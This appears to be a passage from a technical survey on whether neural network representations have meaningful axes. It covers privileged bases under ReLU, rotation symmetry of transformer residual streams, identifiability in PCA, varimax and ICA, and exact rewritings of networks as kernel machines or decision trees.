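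Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the test on two more AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, using ten rotations for each. The count dropped in both, so the drop was not a fluke of one rotation or one network. They also showed that later layers can learn to use rotated features without being given the inverse rotation. When they froze the early layers, rotated their output and retrained the remaining layers from scratch, accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained without rotating.

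Their examples also help explain the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. For some concepts, such as heads, the best rotated coordinate's top images looked highly consistent, but it scored lower than the best single unit over the whole dataset. A reader who saw only the top images would have given the coordinate a name that did not fit most of the other images.

The test is biased because it does not count units that detect something outside the 1,197 concepts. This makes the absolute counts hard to interpret, but it is less of a problem for the comparison, since the original and rotated coordinates are tested against the same concepts. A fifth of the detectors remained after rotation, so a random direction does sometimes match a concept, though much less often than a unit does.

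### Why the units of a ReLU layer are special

The function that a network computes can be written equally well in bases other than the unit basis, so something else must have aligned the units with concepts. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) traces the alignment to the activation function, the nonlinear step that a layer applies to each unit separately. ReLU, the most common choice, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

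A change of coordinates made before the activation function σ, given by an invertible matrix A, can be undone afterwards if some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. With no activation function, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, A can only reorder the axes and multiply each by a positive number. Tripling a value before ReLU triples the result, and swapping two units before ReLU swaps their outputs, but if a rotation mixes two units before ReLU, no later step can recover their original outputs.

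ReLU leaves (0, 1) unchanged and turns (−1, 2) into (0, 2), so the two inputs remain distinct. If we first rotate both by 45°, they become (−0.71, 0.71) and (−2.12, 0.71). ReLU then turns both into (0, 0.71), which makes them indistinguishable to every later layer.

Godfrey and colleagues also proved a converse, that the permitted changes for ReLU are exactly those that map the set of positive unit axes to itself. They showed too that any finite set of rays preserved by all these changes must lie along the axes. The activation function alone therefore determines the axes, up to their order and scale. These axes form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats them differently from all others.

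The effect of a rotation therefore depends heavily on where it is applied. Zhou and colleagues rotated activations that had already passed through ReLU, and retraining the later layers made up for nearly all of the rotation's effect. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the values just before the activation function. In a small convolutional network that classified 92% of images in a standard dataset correctly, they rotated the first layer, froze it, retrained everything after it, and repeated this for each later layer in turn. Accuracy fell substantially, about as much as when the frozen layers were left untrained.

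If the activation function is what aligns concepts with individual units, rotating the axes should not reduce the number of units that match a concept in layers without one. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by running Network Dissection on three image classifiers: a standard ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block of layers; a ResNet-50 without ReLU at those points; and a ConvNeXt, a more recent design that also has no activation function there. Rotation reduced the number of matching units in the standard ResNet-50, left it about the same in the modified one, and increased it in the ConvNeXt.

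The two networks without the activation function also started with far fewer concept units, so they had little alignment to lose and rotation did no harm. The rise in the ConvNeXt is harder to explain. The symmetry argument predicts no change on average, but a rise suggests that the original axes were worse than random ones. Godfrey and colleagues call this interesting but don't explain it. They tested only one network of each type, so the rise may be peculiar to that network.

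The symmetry argument shows that ReLU singles out the unit axes, but not that anything a person can name will lie along them. The evidence linking the axes to human concepts comes from experiments, and the link depends on the training method. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales the activations during training, clearly reduced the number of concept detectors even though it slightly improved accuracy. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

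Separately trained networks also don't end up with the same axes. Brown and colleagues took two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and paired their units so that the matched units varied together as much as possible. The match hardly improved as they made the networks up to 32 times wider, and in all but the narrowest it was worse than between two untrained networks. So although each network has a privileged basis, names for one network's units don't carry over to the other's.

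### The residual stream has no built-in axes

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, carries information between its layers in a residual stream. The stream has one vector for each position in the text, and every layer reads these vectors and adds to them. The layers contain activation functions, but none is applied to the stream itself, so the ReLU argument for reading a vector along its coordinates doesn't apply there.

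In fact, one can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model computes. Let h be the vector in the stream, and suppose a layer reads it with a matrix U, applies an activation function σ and writes the result back with a matrix V. The new vector is h + Vσ(Uh). Now rotate the stream to Qh, and replace U with UQᵀ and V with QV. The layer then produces

Qh + QVσ(UQᵀQh) = Q(h + Vσ(Uh)),

which is the old result, rotated. The activation function receives exactly the same numbers as before. After the last layer, one multiplies the matrix that converts the stream into scores for the next word by Qᵀ, and the scores don't change either. The same Q has to serve every layer, because the stream passes from one to the next.

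Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer uses it. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation doesn't change, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. This second step depends on the choice of axes, but one can fold the learned numbers into the matrices that follow. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists rotation of the residual stream among the symmetries of a transformer with the numbers folded in, meaning that the rotated weights are the same model in every observable respect.

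Although rotating the axes leaves the function unchanged, a trained model's stream does not look much the same along every set of axes. According to Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, the stream has no preferred directions before training, but earlier studies found that training makes the statistics of some coordinate axes differ systematically from the rest.

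A likely cause is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes rotations of the residual stream as symmetries of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. But it lists Adam, whose family of methods dominates the training of large models, among the update rules that do not preserve this symmetry. Adam scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the result depends on the coordinates.

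A simplified version of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry shows the effect. For the gradient (2, 1), the step is along (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45° gives (0.71, 2.12), whose signs are also (1, 1), and rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), a different direction. Plain gradient descent would take the same step both times. Two rotated copies of a transformer that start out computing the same function can therefore come to compute different functions when trained with Adam. This explains how the axes could become special, though it does not prove that Adam is the main reason they do.

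These axes stand out because of their unusual statistics, but nobody has shown that they mean anything. Guda notes that earlier work described them as anomalous but did not connect them to any role in the model. A privileged basis can therefore be as uninterpretable as a random one.

Guda proposes a different reference point, the model's output vocabulary. Each word or word fragment that the model can output has its own read-out direction, and the inner product of that direction with the final stream vector gives the score for that output. This score is an explicit feature with an obvious name, "how strongly the model favours this word next". Rotating the axes doesn't change it, because the read-out directions rotate with the stream. In eighteen models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters, Guda found that the variation most closely tied to the predicted word occupied a narrow region,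 with fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands on prompts that call for a one-word answer. The other dimensions were only weakly aligned with the next word, but disrupting them still changed what the models wrote. So the vocabulary provides names for only a minority of the directions the model computes with.

### Moving a dictionary between networks

If nothing in the architecture fixes the axes of the stream, two training runs might end with the same information in differently rotated coordinates. McCann tested this with nine versions of Pythia-70m, a public language model with about 70 million parameters and a 512-dimensional stream. The versions share an architecture but differ in their random seeds, which determine the starting weights, among other things.

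The test used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. McCann trained one on the stream of the first network and applied it to the other eight, at seven places in the stream. He measured the share of variance it explained, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation. The mean share ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across places, and it was negative, meaning worse than guessing the average, at every place from the output of the third layer onwards.

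He then ran the same text through both networks and computed the single rotation that brought one set of activations as close as possible to the other. After this rotation, the borrowed dictionary explained between 0.85 and 0.99 of the variance. Rotation also helped within a single training run, where a dictionary from an early version of the first network scored −0.86 on the finished version before a fitted rotation and 0.73 after it.

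McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The study has one author and covers small models, and its measurements don't fully support this conclusion.

High reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it sounds. In a much smaller transformer that McCann also studied, the dictionary explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and the same correlations between coordinates as the real activations. A rotation that only aligns the main directions of variance might therefore raise the score considerably, even if the individual features don't correspond. A more direct check is whether the same dictionary entry is active on the same text in both networks. In the Pythia models, the mean correlation was below 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after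 it. This is a real improvement, but the correlation is still well below what the same features in different coordinates would produce.

The evidence for uniform randomness is also limited. McCann's fitted rotations had an average distance of 31.99 from the identity matrix, almost exactly the 32.00 expected for random ones. But this distance depends only on the sum of the diagonal entries, and a random reordering of the 512 axes, which would leave every feature intact, gives about 31.97. He ruled out a simple reordering separately. He also found no difference between the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations and those of random ones. But eigenvalues give only the angles through which a rotation turns its planes, not which planes it turns, so they can't show that all rotations are equally likely. A fit to two poorly related sets of activations could also produce a random-looking rotation.

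Another of his measurements seems hard to reconcile with the claim. He trained a separate dictionary on each network and compared their directions without rotating them. At intermediate layers, the best match for a direction had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 means identical). If the two streams differed by a random rotation, the directions used to reconstruct them should differ by the same rotation. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, and even the best match among 4,096 candidates would usually be below 0.2.

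McCann's explanation is that the part of the autoencoder that writes the reconstruction is similar across networks, while the part that reads the activations is not. But each dictionary must reconstruct its own network's activations, and it is hard to see how nearly the same directions could do that for two randomly rotated streams. One possibility is that all the dictionaries started training from the same random values and stayed close to them, but the paper does not say how they were initialized. It is safe to conclude only that a dictionary that works in one network can fail completely in another with the same design, and that a fitted rotation recovers much of its ability to reconstruct.

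A second 2026 study, Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, supports part of this picture with a different method. Oskin trained 12-layer transformers with 125 million parameters and aligned two that differed only in their seeds, using their read-out directions, on which they agreed. The directions representing concepts in the earlier layers still differed by about 90° between the two models, as expected of unrelated directions in so many dimensions.

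During training, Oskin also inserted a fixed rotation partway through the network, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. In another experiment, he chose a random basis before training and added a pressure for the activations to be uncorrelated along its axes. The layers concerned ended up using that basis, and the models' performance on later tests did not change. This too is one researcher's work on small models, but choosing the basis in advance gives stronger evidence than comparing finished networks. It suggests that the task leaves the choice of axes in those layers largely open.

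### Is the readable basis still there?

Someone who thinks explicitness is enough can fairly reply that a rotation loses no information. Multiplying the scrambled AlexNet layer by Qᵀ restores every detector, and adding and subtracting the rotated window features restores the area and the square of the width. On this view, rotation only hides the readable features, and anyone with the explicit map can recover them.

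The premise is correct, and so is the conclusion for the window. The rotated rules still use width and height, and a person who knows some algebra will soon notice that half the difference between the first two features is the area. But this person knows to look for area. Nothing in the rule x₁²/√2 − x₁x₂ indicates that it should be combined with the other feature.

Rotating 256 coordinates involves choosing 32,640 angles, and searching for a good rotation requires a way to compare them. The kernel can't be used for this because it is the same for every rotation, and accuracy can't because the later layers can compensate. Bau and colleagues could tell the bases apart because they had images that people had labelled with 1,197 concepts. One could use such labels to look for the direction that best matches "lamp" in a rotated layer, without knowing Q. The names would then come from the labels,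 and the search would find only concepts that someone had thought to include.

The reply is strongest for layers with ReLU, because the activation function singles out the axes, and anyone with the whole network, not just one layer's feature map, can read them off. In the scene-trained AlexNet, people could interpret about three quarters of the units along those axes, but someone had to look at the images to find out which ones. In the residual stream, the architecture singles out no axes except the directions that correspond to vocabulary tokens. A reader with a complete list of the weights can compute every coordinate in every rotated basis, but the list does not show which basis, if any, has coordinates that a person could name.

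## What extra assumptions single out one basis

Bases related by a rotation give the same inner products, so any rule for choosing among them must use something besides the map. It can use statistics of the inputs, a preference for simple weights, or a record of the conditions under which the data were collected. Statisticians study this choice as a question of identifiability. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data.

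*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the definition with coins. The bias of a real coin is identifiable because enough tosses reveal it. Suppose instead that a computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean and spread of 1 from a mean and spread of 2, which both give 84% heads. Data can likewise fail to determine the axes of a feature space.

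### Ordering the axes by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes as its first axis the direction in which the data vary most. Each later axis is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If two test scores each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the variance is 1.6 along the diagonal on which both scores rise together and 0.4 along the other diagonal. PCA therefore returns scaled versions of the sum and the difference of the scores. If the correlation is zero, the variance is 1 in every direction, and every pair of perpendicular axes meets the criterion equally well.

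In a real sample the variances never tie exactly, so PCA software always returns definite axes. In *The curse of isotropy*, Szwagier and Pennec (2023) ran PCA on each of 25 samples from a perfectly round two-dimensional bell curve, and the axes pointed in all directions.

To decide when a near-tie should count as a tie, they compared a model that gives two neighbouring components separate variances with one that gives them a common variance. Their criterion rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. With 1,000 samples, it favours the common variance whenever the gap is less than about 21% of the larger variance, so variances of 1 and 0.8 count as tied. All but one of the classical datasets they tested had at least one such pair, and the ties also affected the leading components, which are the ones people usually interpret. The criterion is known to favour simple models, but the alternatives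 they tried still gave thresholds of around 10% to 20%.

Szwagier and Pennec suggest interpreting the whole subspace that the tied components span. In 500 small patches cut from photographs of flowers, the five leading components did not look particularly interpretable one by one. When they grouped the components into a plane and a three-dimensional space and generated patches from each, they saw coarse patterns that appeared in every orientation. A person can describe such a family of patterns, even though PCA's choice of axes within each subspace is arbitrary.

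Variance also depends on units. Measuring a window's width in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, which can make the first principal component point almost entirely along the width axis.

### Preferring simple loadings

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain test results, models the observed scores x as

x = Bz + noise,

where z is a short list of hidden factors and B is a table of loadings, the weights that connect each factor to each score. The standard version assumes that the factors are independent Gaussians with variance 1. For any rotation P, replacing B with BP and z with Pᵀz leaves the product unchanged, and the rotated factors are again independent Gaussians with variance 1. The data therefore can't distinguish between the two sets of loadings.

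Suppose an exam has two language questions and two mathematics questions. In one solution, the first factor has loadings of 0.8 on the language questions and zero on the others, and the second factor has the reverse. Rotating the factors by 45° gives one factor with loadings of 0.57 on all four questions and another with loadings of 0.57 on one subject and −0.57 on the other. A reader might call the first pair "language" and "mathematics" and the second pair "general ability" and "better at one subject than the other". The two solutions fit the exam results equally well, and both are easy to name.

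Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, is the most popular rule for choosing a rotation. It picks the one that maximizes the variance of the squared loadings within each factor. In the first solution, each factor's squared loadings are 0.64, 0.64, 0 and 0, with a variance of about 0.10. In the second they are all 0.32, with a variance of zero. Varimax therefore picks the first, "language" and "mathematics", in which each question belongs to a single factor. According to *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (2024), researchers in fields such as Earth science use varimax because experts more often recognize the resulting variables, even though the fit is the same.

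Rohe and Zeng (2020) offer an explanation for this success in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. The objection to rotation assumes Gaussian factors, and by a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that every rotation leaves unchanged. Rohe and Zeng proved that varimax can recover independent factors whose tails are heavy enough, as measured by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and must be higher for varimax to work. It is always higher for a factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, so a table of mostly zeros is evidence that the condition holds.

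They applied this to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, recording which of 102,660 words each one contained. Plotted on pairs of principal components, the articles formed streaks that radiated from the centre at odd angles to the axes. Varimax rotated the streaks onto the axes, so an article with a large value on one axis usually had values near zero on the others. Preferring simple loadings therefore assumes something about the data, and that assumption can be wrong. If language and mathematics were independent Gaussian abilities, varimax would still return an answer, but the exam results would give no reason to prefer it to "general ability".

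### Two sources and a square

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses the same loophole more generally. It assumes that the data are a linear mixture x = As of independent sources, as when several microphones each record several speakers at once, and it looks for axes along which the coordinates are independent. ICA usually starts by rescaling the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction. PCA can then no longer single out any axes, because it distinguishes them by variance, and ICA only has to find a rotation.

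Take two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round, and it stays exactly as round after any rotation, so even infinitely many points would not indicate the original axes.

Two independent uniform sources, each with variance 1, range from about −1.73 to 1.73, and their points fill a square. After a 45° rotation, the points fill a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because when the first is at its maximum of 2.45, the second must be zero. Someone who receives only the rotated points can still recover the original axes, because they are parallel to the diamond's sides.

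An algorithm can also find the original axes by measuring kurtosis, which is furthest from 3 along them. It is 1.8 along the axes, 2.25 at 30° to them and 2.4 at 45°, because adding independent sources makes the result more like a Gaussian. For the two Gaussian sources, it is 3 at every angle. Even the square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the order and signs of the sources remain undetermined. Their scale is also undetermined, since doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves the data unchanged.

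ICA recovers the sources, up to order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove this general theorem for smooth densities. If both the sources and a rotated version of them are independent, the logarithm of the joint density is a sum of one-variable functions in both coordinate systems, so its mixed second derivatives are zero in both. At every point, the rotation must therefore turn the diagonal matrix of second derivatives of the sources' log densities into another diagonal matrix. When the entries of the first matrix all differ, the rotation can only reorder axes and flip signs. A Gaussian with variance 1 has the entry −1 everywhere, so two Gaussians always have equal entries, and any rotation of the two keeps them independent. One Gaussian is allowed because the other sources' entries vary from point to point, so all the entries differ at some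 point.

### Why independence is too weak for nonlinear maps

Neural networks are nonlinear, so we next let the data be any smooth, invertible function of the sources, x = f(s). Independence then no longer determines the axes. Georges Darmois showed why with a construction in 1952, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized in 1999.

One can turn people's heights and weights into two independent components by keeping height as the first and using the percentage of people of the same height who weigh less as the second. Among people of any given height, this percentage is spread evenly between 0 and 100, so it is independent of height. Starting with weight and using the percentage of people of the same weight who are shorter also gives an independent pair, as does starting with height plus weight or almost any other smooth combination. One can also stretch each component to have any distribution,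 so assuming non-Gaussian sources doesn't help. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that this construction gives independent components even when the real sources were dependent. Finding independent components is therefore no evidence that they are the sources.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used a related construction against methods that claimed to separate the factors behind images without labels. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one coordinate. Suppose each image shows a disc whose size and brightness are independent, and record both as percentiles between 0 and 1. A disc of size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 goes through three steps:

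1. Replace each percentile with the standard Gaussian value at that percentile, which gives 1.28 and 0.
2. Rotate by 45°, which gives 0.91 and 0.91.
3. Turn each value back into a percentile, which gives 0.82 and 0.82.

Because the Gaussian pair has the same distribution after rotation, the new coordinates are again independent and uniform. The whole transformation maps the square onto itself, so the square's sides can't identify the original coordinates as they did in the linear case. Each new coordinate mixes size and brightness: shrinking the disc to size 0.5 at the same brightness changes both from 0.82 to 0.5. An image generator could take the new coordinates, reverse the three steps and draw the disc, and it would produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no method that uses only the images can favour size and brightness over these mixtures. The same steps work for two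 or more independent factors, and with infinitely many rotations.

The theorem applies to arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. They trained over 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets with known factors and 50 random seeds per setting. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without using the true factors. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) leaves open the possibility that some model naturally settles on the disentangled solution. In that case, the architecture or the training procedure would supply the missing criterion.

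### What side information adds

One remedy is to observe the same sources under different conditions. Suppose the first of the two Gaussian sources from earlier has variance 4 in a second recording, while the other stays at 1. The coordinates at 45° are independent in the first recording but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. Only the original axes, up to order and sign, give independent coordinates in both recordings.

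Hyvärinen and Morioka extended this idea to nonlinear maps in 2016. They divided a time series into segments in which the sources have different distributions. The log density of the data in each segment contains a term for how f stretches space. This term is the same in every segment, so subtracting one segment's log density from another's removes it. The differences give linear equations relating functions of any two candidate sets of sources. If there are more segments than sources and the segments vary enough, these functions can differ only by a linear transformation, which linear ICA resolves. Each source is still determined only up to a function of that source alone, and in the simplest models the method recovers only its square.

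Segments can be stretches of time, but *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) also lists class labels and the domain a sample comes from as choices. Whatever the extra variable is, it has to change the distributions of the sources.

Interventions give stronger information and also work when the sources influence one another. The review *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025, revised January 2026) gives the example of biologists who switch off one gene at a time and measure thousands of others. The hidden variables are groups of genes that act together. The review reports a result by Buchholz and colleagues for nonlinear maps, which assumes that the hidden variables are Gaussian and influence one another linearly. Under these assumptions, each hidden variable can be recovered, up to order and rescaling, along with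 the causal links between them, if every hidden variable has an experiment that cuts it off from its causes. Other results drop the linear and Gaussian assumptions but require two such experiments per variable. With a trained network, nobody has a list of the hidden variables in advance, so it is hard to know whether a set of experiments covers them all.

Class labels can also help by serving as the training target. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) build on a theorem that a network trained to classify recovers the hidden variables up to a linear transformation. The theorem assumes that the data are clustered in a particular way, that the network reaches the best possible loss, and that it has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables. Even under these assumptions, the theorem does not determine the axes, so Klindt and colleagues propose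 choosing them by sparsity, as varimax does.

One can also restrict the map instead of using side information. For example, one can require each hidden variable to have at least two "anchor" measurements that depend on it alone, as the exam questions do in the varimax solution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) derives guarantees for individual concepts in generative models from a principle of causal minimality. Such theorems usually assume exact knowledge of the data distribution, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) studies how many samples recovery takes in practice.

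### A unique axis without a name

If their assumptions hold, these results guarantee that everyone who applies the procedure to enough data gets the same axes, but not that anyone can say what the axes mean. Moran and Aragam state that identifiability is not sufficient for interpretability and cite PCA, whose components are well defined but often lack a clear interpretation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treats the "true" variables in such theorems as formal reference points. On that reading, a theorem specifies which distinctions one can recover from the available data and assumptions, but doesn't establish that the world has one correct list of concepts.

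For example, suppose every image is the sum of random amounts of two fixed, perpendicular patterns of television static, each with 784 random grey values. The two amounts are independent and uniform. If one amount varies more than the other, PCA finds both patterns. If their variances are equal, ICA finds them. A second laboratory with new images would get the same two axes, apart from order and sign, and these would be the correct axes because the images were built from them. But each coordinate, like a random Fourier feature, depends on 784 random weights, so a person looking at a new image could not guess the coordinate's value.

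This example conflicts with Klindt and colleagues' explicit assumption that true features are more interpretable than linear combinations of them, which they use to judge recovered features when the true ones are unknown. In the static example, neither the true features nor their combinations are interpretable. In the exam example, if the true factors are language and mathematics, their sum is "general ability", which is just as easy to name.

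The assumption may still hold often enough to be useful. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues that compared two ways of turning word statistics into coordinates. For each coordinate tested, people saw several words that scored highly on it and one that didn't belong, and tried to pick out the intruder. Precision was 46% for a method closely related to PCA and 92% for one that required sparse, non-negative coordinates. But the sparse method did more than rotate the other method's axes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of axes.

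Even when a recovered coordinate corresponds to something familiar, a reader may not be able to predict its value. Many of the nonlinear theorems recover each source only up to an arbitrary one-variable function. If a coordinate contains only the square of the temperature in degrees Celsius, it has the same value at −10° and at 10°, and someone who knows it as "the temperature coordinate" will misread it when the temperature is below zero.

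Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) therefore argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that disentanglement is not enough, and that the coordinates must also match a particular person's concepts. They note that a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. A theorem about the data distribution contains no information about who will read the result, so Moran and Aragam turn to concept labels and other annotations to supply it.

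Unique axes can be useful even if no one knows what they mean. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that the components deep networks learn are often very difficult to interpret, but that a single component could still work as a biomarker, a measurement that helps to diagnose a disease. The biomarker has to be the same coordinate in every hospital, but doctors can use it before anyone knows what it measures.

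## Exact rewritings of a trained network

A trained network's weights already describe it explicitly, but theorists have shown that it can also be rewritten as a kernel built from gradients, as a weighted comparison with its training examples, or as a decision tree. People generally consider kernel machines and decision trees easier to understand than neural networks, so these rewritings seem more likely than a change of axes to help people understand the network.

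### One feature for every weight

In theoretical work the neural tangent kernel, whose features are the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, often belongs to an idealized network of infinite width, whose weights hardly move during training. The empirical neural tangent kernel belongs to a real network with its actual weights w₁, …, w_P:

K(x, y) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂wⱼ) · (∂f(y)/∂wⱼ).

A network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·ReLU(wx), where w = 2 and v = 3, computes 6x for positive x. Its derivative is 2x with respect to v and 3x with respect to w, so the input 1 has the features (2, 3), the input 2 has the features (4, 6), and the kernel between them is 8 + 18 = 26.

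In a larger network, the feature for a weight is the activation that enters the weight, multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to the unit the weight feeds into. For the last layer that sensitivity is 1, so those features are the activations of the last hidden units. The gradient map therefore contains those activations, whether or not people can interpret them, and a product of two quantities for every earlier weight.

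Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, has about 270 million weights, and therefore about 270 million gradient features for each of the 262,144 tokens (words or word fragments) it can choose among at each step. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that even a smaller case, with 100 million weights, 1,000 texts and 100 outputs, would need 40,000 gigabytes of storage. Lin avoids storing the features by using a procedure that only multiplies the kernel matrix by vectors.

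The features also depend on details of the weights that don't affect the output. With w = 6 and v = 1, the one-unit network still computes 6x, but the input 1 now has the features (6, 1), and the kernel between 1 and 2 is 74 instead of 26. Unlike a rotation, this change alters the kernel. If one gradient feature is larger than another, the difference may only reflect how training happened to divide the factor of 6 between the two layers.

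### A weighted sum over training examples

A kernel machine predicts by comparing a new input with stored examples. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) derived a formula of this kind for any network trained by gradient descent in very small steps.

Let ℓᵢ′ be the rate at which the loss on training example i rises as the network's output for that example rises. For squared error, this is the prediction minus the target, up to a constant. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the total loss, so by the chain rule the output for any input x changes at the rate

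df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ · K_t(x, xᵢ),

where K_t is the empirical tangent kernel at time t. Each example pushes the output for x in proportion to the example's current error and to how well its gradient matches the gradient of x. Adding up these pushes over the whole of training gives the total change in f(x). Domingos defined the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the total of K_t(x, xᵢ) over training, divided each example's push by it and obtained

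f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here b is the untrained network's output, and aᵢ is an average of −ℓᵢ′ that gives more weight to the times when the gradients of x and xᵢ matched best.

Domingos wrote that this result "greatly ameliorates" deep networks' lack of interpretability. On his account, the weights are a sum of training examples, each represented by its gradient, and the path kernel specifies how to compare a new input with them. He also doubted that deep learning discovers new representations, because gradient descent only selects from features that the architecture already defines.

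In an ordinary kernel machine each aᵢ is a fixed number, but here both aᵢ and b depend on x, as Domingos noted in a remark after his proof. Suppose −ℓᵢ′ for one example is 1 early in training and 0.1 later. The example's coefficient is then 1 for a new input whose gradient matches the example's only early on, and 0.1 for an input whose gradient matches only later. If the coefficients can vary with x, any function f can be written in this form with a single stored example x₁, by setting a₁(x) = (f(x) − b)/K(x, x₁), as long as the kernel is never zero.

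Domingos also gave a version in which every coefficient is −1 and the similarity measure includes the errors. But the similarity of two training examples then depends on which one's error is used, so the measure is not symmetric and therefore not a kernel.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call the dependence on x "difficult to interpret" and prefer to stop at the sum of pushes over time. They point out that the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine at each moment, a weaker claim than the one in Domingos's title. They also extend the formula to training steps of ordinary size, with an error that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes.

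Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) removed that error in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. Suppose the output is w² and one training step moves w from 1 to 1.2. The gradient at the start is 2, which gives an estimate of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the change in output, but the true change is 0.44. The average gradient along the step is 2.2, which gives exactly 0.44. Bell and colleagues therefore average the new input's gradient along each step, but take the training examples' gradients at the start of the step, because gradient descent uses those to update the weights.

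The result is one kernel machine per training step. These combine into a single kernel machine, with coefficients that don't depend on the input x, if the loss derivatives ℓᵢ′ stay constant during training. Bell and colleagues show that the derivatives are constant for the standard classification loss when one treats the log-probabilities as the outputs, because raising the log-probability of the correct class by one always lowers the loss by one. The network must also initially give the same output for every input, which they arrange by starting with the last layer's weights at zero.

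Some classifiers can be written exactly as kernel machines with fixed coefficients, but the feature map consists of gradients from throughout training. A network with a million weights and 10,000 training steps has 10 billion features per output, even counting only the gradients at the start of each step. The map is also defined differently for training inputs and new inputs, so the same image can have two sets of features, depending on whether it is used as a training input or a new one.

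This form divides a prediction into one contribution per training example, so a reader can sort the contributions and look at the largest. But they can't look at two images and guess their kernel value, as they roughly could with the Gaussian kernel, because this kernel compares gradients rather than appearances.

In simple cases the two kinds of similarity may agree. Courtois and colleagues trained a network with 151 weights to separate points on a circle from points in a smaller disc inside it. The 100 training points closest to a given point according to the kernel were similar, though not identical, to the 100 closest by ordinary distance. A linear classifier using the 151 gradient features also separated the two groups perfectly. This was to be expected, because the features include the last hidden layer's activations, and the network's own output is a weighted sum of them.

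Courtois and colleagues' harder task was to fill in the inside of a closed outline. In the one-dimensional version, the network receives a row of 128 zeros and ones and must determine, at every position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. One architecture, trained on rows with ten ones, solved rows with twenty ones almost perfectly. After a small change to one layer, training no longer reached the solution. Domingos's formula has the same form in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether the network has learned the counting rule. The researchers had to test the networks on new rows to find out.

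### A linear formula for every pattern of active units

Once one knows which ReLU units are active for an input, meaning that their output is not zero, the rest of the calculation is linear. For one hidden layer,

f(x) = V·D(x)·W·x,

where W and V are the weight matrices, and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The list of ones and zeros is the activation pattern, and all inputs with the same pattern share one linear formula.

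The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes the absolute difference between a window's width, x₁, and its height, x₂. The corresponding decision tree checks whether x₁ − x₂ is positive, then whether x₂ − x₁ is. Of its four leaves, one gives x₁ − x₂ for wide windows, one gives x₂ − x₁ for tall windows, and one gives zero for square windows. No window reaches the fourth, because the two differences can't both be positive.

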